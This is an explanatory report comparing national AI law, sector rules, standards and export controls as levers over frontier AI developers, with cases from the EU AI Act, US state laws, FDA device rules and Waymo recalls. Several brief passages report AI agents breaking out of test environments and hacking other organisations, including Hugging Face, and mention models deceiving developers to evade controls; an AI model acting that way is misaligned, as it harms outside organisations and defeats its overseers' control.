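# Regulating AI developers through sector rules, technical standards and trade, compared with national law

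## What is being compared, and what gives a rule leverage over an AI developer?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through the companies that build and sell it. Some governments have passed general laws on AI, such as the European Union's AI Act. Nearly all have older rules for medical devices, vehicles or banks, which also apply when AI is used in those sectors. Standards bodies publish documents on how to test and manage AI systems. Trade officials set the terms on which products and services cross borders. These measures overlap, and they differ a good deal in how much they can make a developer do.

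The companies at issue are mostly frontier developers, which train general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. This makes it awkward to regulate under product law, which developed around objects with a known use and a clear moment of sale. A developer may also use a model for serious work long before selling it, or without ever selling it.

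### From training run to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the making of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run that data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a "base model" with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. In post-training, they shape the model's behaviour with example answers and rewards for good outputs, alternating this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then combine the model with other parts, such as a chat window, content filters and web access, to make a usable system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. The last two stages are deploying the system,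 then monitoring and updating it. The stages overlap in practice, and different companies sometimes carry out different ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A company can deploy an AI system to outsiders or only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. This stage differs from development because the system is already doing useful work. Outside customers usually reach a model through an online interface, while the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) on servers it controls, so it can still change the model or switch it off. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can then recall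 the model, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

A regulator can act on something different at each step. The table lists possible points of intervention, whether or not any government uses them today.

| Step | Where a regulator could step in |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | Limits on what data developers may use; records of where it came from |
| Pre-training | Reports or licences for large training runs; control over access to chips |
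| Post-training and testing | Compulsory tests; access for outside evaluators |
| Use inside the company | Reports on internal systems; inspections; security requirements |
| Release online or as weights | Conditions or approval before release |
| Building into a product | Approval of the finished product |
| After release | Incident reports; orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model |

A rule on pre-training, at the top of the table, covers every later use of the model, but at that stage nobody knows exactly what the model will be able to do, since new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. A rule on a finished product, at the bottom, can be exact because the use is known, but it doesn't cover the model's other uses. Policies often cover some steps and skip others, which is why *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) gives separate marks for design, for development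 and testing, for deployment and monitoring, and for retirement.

Regulators most easily miss the step where a company uses its own AI systems internally. Kwon and Casper trace this to three assumptions that AI rules inherited from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that the danger comes from outside users, and that duties start when a product enters the market. Internal systems fit these assumptions badly. They often run with fewer safeguards than the public versions, and some can write code or launch new training runs. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

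### The routes, and how they combine

A national AI law here means a general law on AI that a government makes for its own territory, and the term includes European Union and US state laws. A sector rule covers one industry, such as medical devices or vehicles, and applies to AI when it is used in that industry. A technical standard is a document from a standards body that sets out how to make, test or manage something. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Trade measures are government rules on cross-border commerce.

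The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, drew a related distinction in 2023 between "horizontal" regulation, meaning one comprehensive law for AI's many effects, and "vertical" regulation, meaning separate rules for particular applications. It found that neither is fully sufficient alone. A general law cannot spell out what every application must do, so the AI Act states broad requirements and relies on European standards bodies to make them precise. China started with separate rules for recommendation algorithms and AI-generated media, but then had developers under both sets of rules file their algorithms in a shared registry.

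When a law relies on a standard for its detail, weak drafting in the standard weakens the law, and the Carnegie Endowment noted that industry has historically driven the standards process. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether laws are generally more effective than standards, because much depends on which law refers to which standard and on what a company risks by ignoring both.

Governments also have leverage as buyers, which spans these categories. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the government's "power of the pen", its laws and regulations, with its "power of the purse", which includes the conditions it sets as a buyer. A purchasing contract can oblige a supplier to follow a voluntary standard without any new law. This matters most where the state is the customer, as it is for military AI.

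### Three trade tools that are easy to confuse

People use the phrase "trade rules" for three quite different things. An ordinary toaster shows the difference.

Suppose a company makes toasters in one country and sells them in another. The importing country may refuse any toaster that fails an electrical safety test, so the company must meet this condition on imports or lose the sale. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, calls such a requirement a "technical regulation", meaning a document on product characteristics "with which compliance is mandatory". It uses "standard" for a document that companies may choose to follow.

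The importing country has also made promises to other governments about how it will use such tests. According to the WTO's summary page, *Technical barriers to trade*, members may protect health and safety, but their requirements must not discriminate or create unnecessary obstacles to trade. These promises restrain the regulator. They place no obligations on the toaster company, which cannot enforce them by itself. Disputes under the agreement are between governments, and a guide from the U.S. Department of Commerce tells American businesses to bring their complaints to the department. A trade treaty may therefore leave a country less free to regulate, even while it encourages countries to base their requirements on the same international standards.

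Under an export control, the toaster company's own government requires a licence before listed goods, software or know-how may go abroad. Such controls have also covered AI models.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, a frontier developer, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026)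 reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. For almost three weeks, a measure aimed at foreigners had also cut off American customers. The order also restricted access within the company, where a condition on imports would not have applied because nothing was being imported.

### A test of leverage

Leverage here means how much a rule can change what a developer does. A strict text can have very little of it. Four questions bring out most of what matters:

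- What triggers the rule? It may be a sale, a training run above a certain size, an accident, or the sending of something abroad.
- Whom does it bind? The duty may fall on the developer, or on an importer, a product maker or a government.
- What does the developer lose by refusing? The loss may be one contract, a whole market, a fine, or the right to operate at all.
- How can the developer escape? It might leave the country, make a separate version for it, or arrange its affairs so that the trigger never occurs.

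The toaster rule applies when someone offers a toaster for sale in the importing country. The duty may fall on the importer, in which case the rule affects the manufacturer when the importer stops ordering. A manufacturer that refuses to comply loses its sales only in that country. It will probably redesign the toaster if half its income comes from there, but may leave the market if only one per cent does. The rule doesn't cover the toasters in the factory's own canteen, because nobody offers them for sale abroad.

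Escape needs more care, because a company that stays in the market still has a choice. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, separate the two decisions. The company first decides whether the market is worth keeping. If it is, the company then decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or to keep a second, non-compliant version for the rest of the world. Their reasoning comes down to a comparison of profits outside the regulated market. The company sells one version everywhere if

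$$R_c - V_c > R_n - V_n - F - D$$

On the left, $R_c$ is the revenue it would earn elsewhere from the compliant product, and $V_c$ is the running cost of compliance on those sales. On the right, $R_n$ and $V_n$ are the same quantities for the non-compliant product, $F$ is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules separately, and $D$ is the cost of maintaining two production processes. A simplifying assumption is that a product that meets the strict rules also meets everyone else's, which is false when two countries' requirements conflict.

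Suppose the safer toaster costs €1 more to make, sells equally well, and faces no other rules abroad, while a second production line would cost €1.5 million a year. A company that sells one million toasters in the rest of the world would pay €1 million extra to make them all safe. That is cheaper than a second line, so the company follows the importing country's rule even where it has no legal force. At two million toasters, the extra cost would be €2 million, so the company would build the second line even though the rule is the same.

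Whether an AI developer finds it cheaper to comply everywhere or only where a rule applies depends on what the rule demands. If it requires a notice at the start of a chat, the developer can show the notice in one country and drop it in the next. If it requires changes to pre-training, a separate version may mean a second, very large training run, which can make a single compliant model the cheaper option. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early forking and treat it as one of the crucial factors. Market size also matters. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15 per cent or more, but they wrote before the AI Act became law and relied on rough estimates of spending and GDP, so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude.

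AI differs from the toaster in the penalties a developer faces and in the developer's ability to avoid a rule by waiting. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A Commission spokesman added in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a developer can also hold a model back from a strict market for months while releasing it elsewhere. It loses some sales for a while, and the rule doesn't change the model used in other markets. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) covers a study which found that data protection rules have slowed the release of language models in Europe.

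### The example developer

The example developer in this comparison is an invented frontier AI company that trains one general-purpose model in its home country and puts it to four uses. It sells access to customers abroad through an online interface. It licenses the model to a manufacturer that builds it into a medical device. Its own researchers use the model to write code and run experiments for the next model. It also supplies the model to a defence ministry.

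The test gives a different result in each of the four places, even though the weights are the same. Online sale is most like the toaster example, because a foreign government can set conditions on access to its market. But no physical goods pass through customs, and the definitions in the WTO agreement on technical barriers leave out services, so it is uncertain how far the treaty's rules for toasters apply. When the model is used in a medical device, the sector rule applies first to the device manufacturer. The manufacturer may then ask the example developer for test results or notice of changes, and the developer can refuse and lose that customer. How much the loss matters depends on how much of the developer's income comes from medicine, which for a general-purpose model may be very little.

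In the company's own research, the developer sells nothing, so a condition on sale doesn't apply, even though the stakes are high. A domestic law on training or an export control on access by foreign staff still might. When the defence ministry is the customer, it is part of the state that writes the rules, and a contract may set most of the terms. The developer and the state can each influence the other. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* describes how Anthropic's relationship with the US government ruptured in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

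## What can national law require of AI developers?

The EU's AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, which applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market. The European Commission says this holds wherever the company is established. The example developer sells online access from abroad, so it must meet every duty in the chapter that applies to its model as soon as it offers the model in the EU.

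### Duties and powers in the EU

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must document how they trained and tested the model, and show this to regulators on request. They must give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its limits and meet their own legal obligations. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Developers that release a model under a free and open licence, with its weights public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

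The duty to inform product makers helps the medical-device manufacturer that licenses the example developer's model. In the EU, the developer must give the manufacturer a minimum set of documentation, even if their contract is worth little.

A systemic risk is, roughly, one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Whether a model counts as posing such a risk depends mainly on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, puts the threshold for the basic duties at $10^{23}$ operations and for the heavier ones at $10^{25}$. The Commission can also designate smaller models.

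The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the heavier duties. Providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". They must also keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure to an "adequate" level. This wording leaves much undefined, and most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that fills in the detail.

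The Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity. The office can demand documents. If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model with outside experts and access to source code. After that, it can request measures. The European Commission's *Article 93* says these range from complying with the basic duties to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission may negotiate first and make a company's promises binding, much as it does in competition cases.

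Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must find intent or negligence and hear the company first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for withholding information or access, but the official text sets the same maximum for those failures as for breaking a safety duty.

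These powers are being tested for the first time after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes, since it exempts some research. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal proceedings might open that month or in January. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission has used only the mildest of them in this case, the request for information.

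### Three American states

California was the first state to legislate. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they find and limit catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

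New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The revised text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses California's size and revenue tests. As in California, large developers must send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York goes further by making them register every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

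Both states leave much of the substance of the rules to the developer. In New York the company writes a framework that sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describes its safeguards, and the state can penalise it for breaking that framework. The company can weaken the framework later, but it must publish any material change within thirty days and justify it. The pressure on developers comes largely from publicity. CSIS notes that an earlier version of RAISE would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but legislators removed this. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a way to shut a model down completely. No newer bill in California, New York or Illinois contains that requirement.

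Illinois's SB 315 is the strictest of the three on outside scrutiny because it requires large developers to undergo independent audits. The audits start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The table draws on CSIS's comparison and the final New York text, and the EU deadlines come from the code of practice.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
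|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Outside evaluation | Optional in the Act; in the code, required with exceptions | Disclose whether used | Disclose how far used | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
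| Societal risks, such as mass manipulation | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

New York's deadline, which looks the strictest, applies only to a "critical safety incident". Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the event might not qualify. The EU's code does cover serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to report them.

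CSIS finds four measures that recur across the laws, bills and voluntary schemes it compared: a safety framework, publication of that framework, assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities, and steps to reduce the risks. The EU and the American states agree on these methods, but the EU's rules cover many more models. In May 2026, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more above only the EU's. The American count is probably too low by now, because it relies on outside estimates of training runs and New York also counts computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

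### Washington and Beijing

The United States has no general federal AI statute. In 2025 Congress considered and dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws". An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the administration also wants legislation. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS points out that the bill's chapter on frontier AI uses the same core measures as the state laws it would displace.

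In the meantime, the federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. An order in June invited companies to give it access to models before release. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) describes an agreement of fewer than 400 words that Trump signed with technology leaders on 30 September. The companies agreed to maintain strong internal controls against cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to make sure that their AI does not unintentionally hack other systems. Internal teams and an independent auditor or evaluator are to oversee this, and the companies will meet regularly. The leaders of Nvidia, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic signed; Microsoft did not. Trump called the deal "morally binding", but it is not law and states no mechanism for holding a company liable. It would score poorly on the third question in the test of leverage, what a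 developer loses by refusing, although a company that openly broke a public promise might invite the legislation it hoped to avoid.

The agreement is weak, but Washington can act more forcefully when it wants to. The order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June was an export control, which did not require an AI statute.

China, by contrast, began with detailed rules for particular uses, as the Carnegie Endowment described in early 2023. Companies running recommendation algorithms had to avoid price discrimination and overly demanding workloads for delivery drivers. Those offering tools for synthetic media had to get consent from people whose faces or voices the tools altered. A shared registry gave officials one place to collect information about different kinds of algorithm, including training data sources and possible security risks. Some requirements were very vague, such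 as a duty to "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The Carnegie Endowment argues that this vagueness shifts power from companies to regulators, who can force almost any change they want. On that reading, a Chinese developer has less room to bargain over what a rule means than a European one, who can take the Commission to court.

### What the fines are worth

Take a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. The highest EU fine would be

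$$0.03 \times \$50\ \text{billion} = \$1.5\ \text{billion}$$

New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, and the EU's maximum is 1,500 times as high. The EU maximum equals about eleven days of the company's revenue, while New York's equals about ten and a half minutes. Later violations in New York carry penalties of up to $3 million each, so it would take about 500 maximum penalties to equal the EU maximum.

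The ratio compares two ceilings, though, and a company deciding whether to obey also cares how likely a penalty is and how much it would save by refusing. If money were all that mattered, it would refuse when

$$S > p \times F$$

where $S$ is the saving from non-compliance, $F$ the fine and $p$ the probability of having to pay it. Suppose a duty costs $500,000 a year in staff time. New York's penalty is enough to make compliance worthwhile if the chance of paying it is above one half. Now suppose that a duty delays a new model and costs the company 1 per cent of its annual revenue, or $500 million. New York's penalty would be useless even if it were certain. The EU's maximum would deter the company only if the chance of paying it were above one third.

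New York's small penalty may therefore be adequate for what the state requires. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so complying mostly adds paperwork for them. A $1 million penalty would be too small to enforce a rule that stopped a profitable release.

The sum also leaves out the power to take a model off the market. If Europe supplied 15 per cent of the company's revenue, a complete ban would cost it $7.5 billion a year, or five times the maximum fine. A ban would be harder for the Commission to use than a fine, since European customers would lose the product too.

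### The Brussels Effect, four years on

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. In the de facto form, companies choose to follow EU rules in other countries because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. In the de jure form, other governments adopt similar rules.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung named five conditions for a de facto Brussels effect. The market is large and dominated by a few multinational companies. EU rules are stricter than those elsewhere, and EU regulators are able to write and enforce them well. Customers and suppliers do not readily leave when compliance makes a product more expensive or less useful, and offering separate versions costs more than offering a single compliant one. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect likely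 for parts of the EU's AI Act, especially the rules for "high-risk" systems such as medical devices. They were more tentative about general-purpose models, for which the draft Act had no dedicated rules at the time.

The first two conditions hold today. A handful of companies dominate frontier AI, and CSIS concludes that EU law covers more models, risks and harms than any US state law. The condition that developers stay in the market holds in part. The large American developers still sell in Europe, but some models were released there late.

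The last condition, that separate versions are costly, holds only for some duties. An evaluation of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks is as valid in Ohio as in Portugal, so a company that has paid for it once has little reason to ignore the result elsewhere. Labels on AI-generated content, which the Act has required since August 2026 with some transition periods, are easier to confine to Europe, as is the notice at the start of a chat.

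It is harder to show that EU law has changed what companies do elsewhere. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found substantial alignment between developers' safety frameworks and the EU's code of practice. But leading developers had promised such frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before work on the code began. The EU may have written down what the companies were already doing, or the EU and the companies may have influenced each other.

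Siegmann and Anderljung described four ways in which EU rules might spread de jure, meaning that other governments adopt similar rules. Governments might copy the rules because they see them as a good blueprint, or encounter them in international bodies. Companies that already follow the rules might lobby for the same ones at home, so that they aren't at a disadvantage to local rivals. The EU might also press for adoption through trade conditions, which they thought implausible for AI. They thought California and China were much more likely than the US federal government to copy EU rules.

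CSIS doubts that American states got their laws from the EU, though the two are similar. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a computing threshold that most state bills still follow and that EU negotiators used as a benchmark. The same experts and companies also took part in work on the rules in both the US and the EU. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired the group that worked on risk mitigation for the EU's code.

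Copying among the states is much easier to trace. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York replaced its own definition of a large developer with California's and cut its maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation. The federal draft bill then followed much the same pattern. Siegmann and Anderljung had mentioned the possibility of such a "California Effect" on federal law, and for general-purpose models the evidence so far supports it better than a Brussels Effect. Their main prediction, about high-risk systems, has not been properly tested because the EU has postponed its rules for those systems.

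A strict state law can also change what companies do even if no other government copies it. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* suggests that companies may design their incident procedures around New York's 72-hour deadline, since doing so would also let them meet California's longer one.

### Where the reach ends

Each of these laws has a territorial limit. RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A developer with its laboratories in another state is still covered if it offers a model to New Yorkers, and must then report on risks from its internal use of that model. But as the Act is worded, it does not cover a model that the company trains and uses only in another state and never offers to anyone in New York. For the example developer's own research, the law of its home country matters most.

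A developer can also keep a product out of a market with strict rules, or threaten to, though it is unlikely to leave the whole EU over documentation duties. A government can order a developer to withdraw a model, which protects people in that country from using it, but the developer can go on selling and improving the model everywhere else.

Enforcement takes people with scarce skills. A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 staff, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Commission handles these cases centrally, which is an advantage over the EU's data protection regime, where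 27 national authorities enforce the rules unevenly. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. That record suggests it may also start AI investigations quickly but take much longer to impose penalties. New York has decided to charge developers for the cost of supervision, which spares its regulator an annual dispute over funding.

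Governments also compete for AI companies, and strict rules tend to soften as a bill advances. CSIS observes that state bills drop their most controversial provisions and become more alike, with California's final text as the benchmark. This simplifies compliance for companies but makes it harder for any one state to require more. Countries face the same difficulty. In September 2026, more than 20 governments, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. According to AFP, the United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, did not sign.

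## How do sector rules reach the developer of a model?

A sector rule usually binds the company that sells or operates the finished product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with the maker of a medical device, road regulators with the maker or operator of a car, and bank supervisors with the bank. If the product contains another company's general-purpose model, its developer is only a supplier, and the regulator may never contact the developer directly.

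Sector rules reach the developer of a model through its customers, which ask for test results and notice of changes and try to get both into the contract. In the United States, the FDA's quality rules for medical devices, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, exempt companies that make only components. But they require device makers to vet their suppliers and, where applicable, to have a written agreement that the supplier will announce relevant changes beforehand. A developer that refuses to sign doesn't break the law, but it may lose the customer.

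### Medical devices

In American law, whether software is a medical device depends on its intended use. A chatbot offered for general questions usually isn't a medical device, even if many people ask it about their health. The same model is a device when a company sells it as a tool for reading scans. A developer can therefore avoid direct FDA regulation by leaving medical products to other companies.

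McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* describes the three routes to market. For 510(k) clearance, the maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no such equivalent. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and usually requires clinical trials.

Once a device is on sale, its maker generally needs a new submission for each significant change. This works better for a hip implant than for software, so FDA accepts a "predetermined change control plan", for which the current guidance is its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan sets out the intended modifications, how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on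 predetermined change control plan*). If FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each one, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr.

The plan works best for changes that the maker controls and can foresee, such as retraining its own image classifier on pictures from a new brand of scanner. A new version of a licensed general-purpose model is harder to plan for because another company decides what goes into it, and even that company may not know which abilities have improved or worsened until training ends.

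FDA has not settled how to handle this. On 18 August 2026 it asked for public feedback on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI. The paper, which poses 26 questions, is not guidance, as Lenz points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that the discussion paper leaves open whether its ideas fit FDA's existing legal powers.

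One idea in it would bring the agency much closer to model developers. Device makers who build on another company's model may not know how it works, and neither may FDA, as the trade outlet MedTech Dive describes. To address this, FDA has proposed "foundation model device master files". A master file is a confidential dossier that a supplier gives directly to the agency. With the supplier's permission, a device maker can refer to the file in its own application without reading it. The developer could thus disclose training and test details to FDA while keeping them from its customers. Filing would not mean that FDA had approved the model. Each device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

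FDA also suggests judging generative devices somewhat as hospitals judge doctors, with benchmark tests and then confirmation in the clinic. The evidence it expects would depend on how independently the device acts and how much clinical harm a wrong output could do. According to the law firm Katten, monitoring after sale might cover the underlying model as well as the device maker's own additions.

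The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) draws on the views of device makers and model providers. The Chamber supports the two-part test of risk but wants clearer criteria, because it believes sharp category boundaries would encourage makers to design products with the boundaries in mind rather than the danger. It also prefers tests of particular clinical tasks to a general finding of "competency". RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments.

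### The example developer's device

Suppose a manufacturer licenses the example developer's model for software that reads a hospital patient's notes and suggests medication changes to the doctor. Suppose also that nothing similar is on the market and FDA accepts the De Novo route.

The manufacturer has to define what the device is for and which patients it suits, then show that the benefits outweigh the risks for that use. It might run the device on past cases where specialists agreed on the right answer, check whether some groups of patients get worse suggestions, and watch what doctors do when the device is wrong. A high score on a public medical exam would prove little, because the questions may have been in the model's training data.

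A manufacturer that builds a product on another company's model depends on the model's developer for much of what it needs to test that product. It needs to know exactly which version of the model it is testing, and needs that version to stay available. It needs enough information about the training data to judge whether its test cases are new to the model. It also needs a list of known failures, news of incidents elsewhere, and warning of changes to the model or to the filters around it. In the EU, the AI Act already entitles the manufacturer to some minimum documentation. In the United States, what it receives depends mostly on the contract.

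The harder part begins after FDA has authorised the device.

| What the developer does | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Releases a new model but keeps the old version running | Carry on monitoring the device |
| Offers an update of a kind that the change control plan covers | Run the tests in the plan, and switch only if the device passes |
| Offers an update that the plan does not cover | Assess the change, and seek a new authorisation if it is significant |
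| Switches off the old version | Move to another version or another developer's model, with fresh evidence, or stop supplying the device |

The situation in the last row can happen, as Anthropic's customers found when the export-control order of June 2026 took two models offline. Even a contract that requires a developer to give a year's notice of its own plans can't prevent a government order. A manufacturer that downloads a model's weights and runs them itself avoids this problem, but it may have no supplier to answer its questions.

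Whether the developer agrees to all this comes down to money. Say that preparing documents fit for FDA and keeping an old version running cost $5 million a year in total, and that each medical customer brings in $500,000 a year in profit. With $n$ such customers, the developer gains by agreeing only if

$$n \times \$0.5\ \text{million} > \$5\ \text{million}$$

so it needs more than ten of them. One manufacturer asking alone will probably get a polite refusal. Eleven that want the same documents and the same frozen version have a fair chance, and a master file would make it easier to serve them all at once. A supplier that sells only to hospitals has far less freedom to refuse, so the same device rules have more leverage over it than over a frontier developer.

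### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, develops the driving software, owns the cars and runs the taxi service. Regulators therefore deal directly with the AI developer, and Waymo's experience in 2026 shows what sector rules can do in such cases.

American vehicle makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no agency approves a car before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts afterwards, mainly through recalls. In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it, a system called type approval. The maker may have to return to the authority if a software update affects something the approval covers. California also has its own permit system for driverless cars. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles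 (DMV) approves where the cars may drive, and its utilities commission approves the plan for passenger safety.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that put too much weight on avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the roadworks. The company restricted freeway driving on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June, and began returning to freeways on 25 June. It carried out the recall through a software update to 3,871 vehicles, none of which had to go back to a garage. Waymo left blank the form's space for the federal safety standard involved, because it was reporting a defect in how the cars drove.

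The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers the permits for public service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). It stays in place until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*.

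Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order applied only in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company told Newsweek that it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto). A flaw found on a Californian freeway may well be present in Phoenix too, so a state permit ended up affecting cars that the state has no power over. Waymo can resume freeway rides outside California whenever it likes.

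The federal process was slower. Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November, eight days after the state's order, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned hand signals from police officers, and Waymo had already finished the update for it. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and at the end of the month Waymo still had no remedy except keeping the cars off freeways.

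NHTSA is also asking whether an earlier fix worked. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software update made in late 2025 because cars that stopped for school buses sometimes set off again too soon. Most of the violations NHTSA is now investigating happened after that update. Engineers who replace a faulty brake part can be fairly sure that the fault is gone. With driving software, they can show that the cars now handle the situations they tested, but this is weaker evidence that the cars will handle new ones, such as a different layout of traffic cones.

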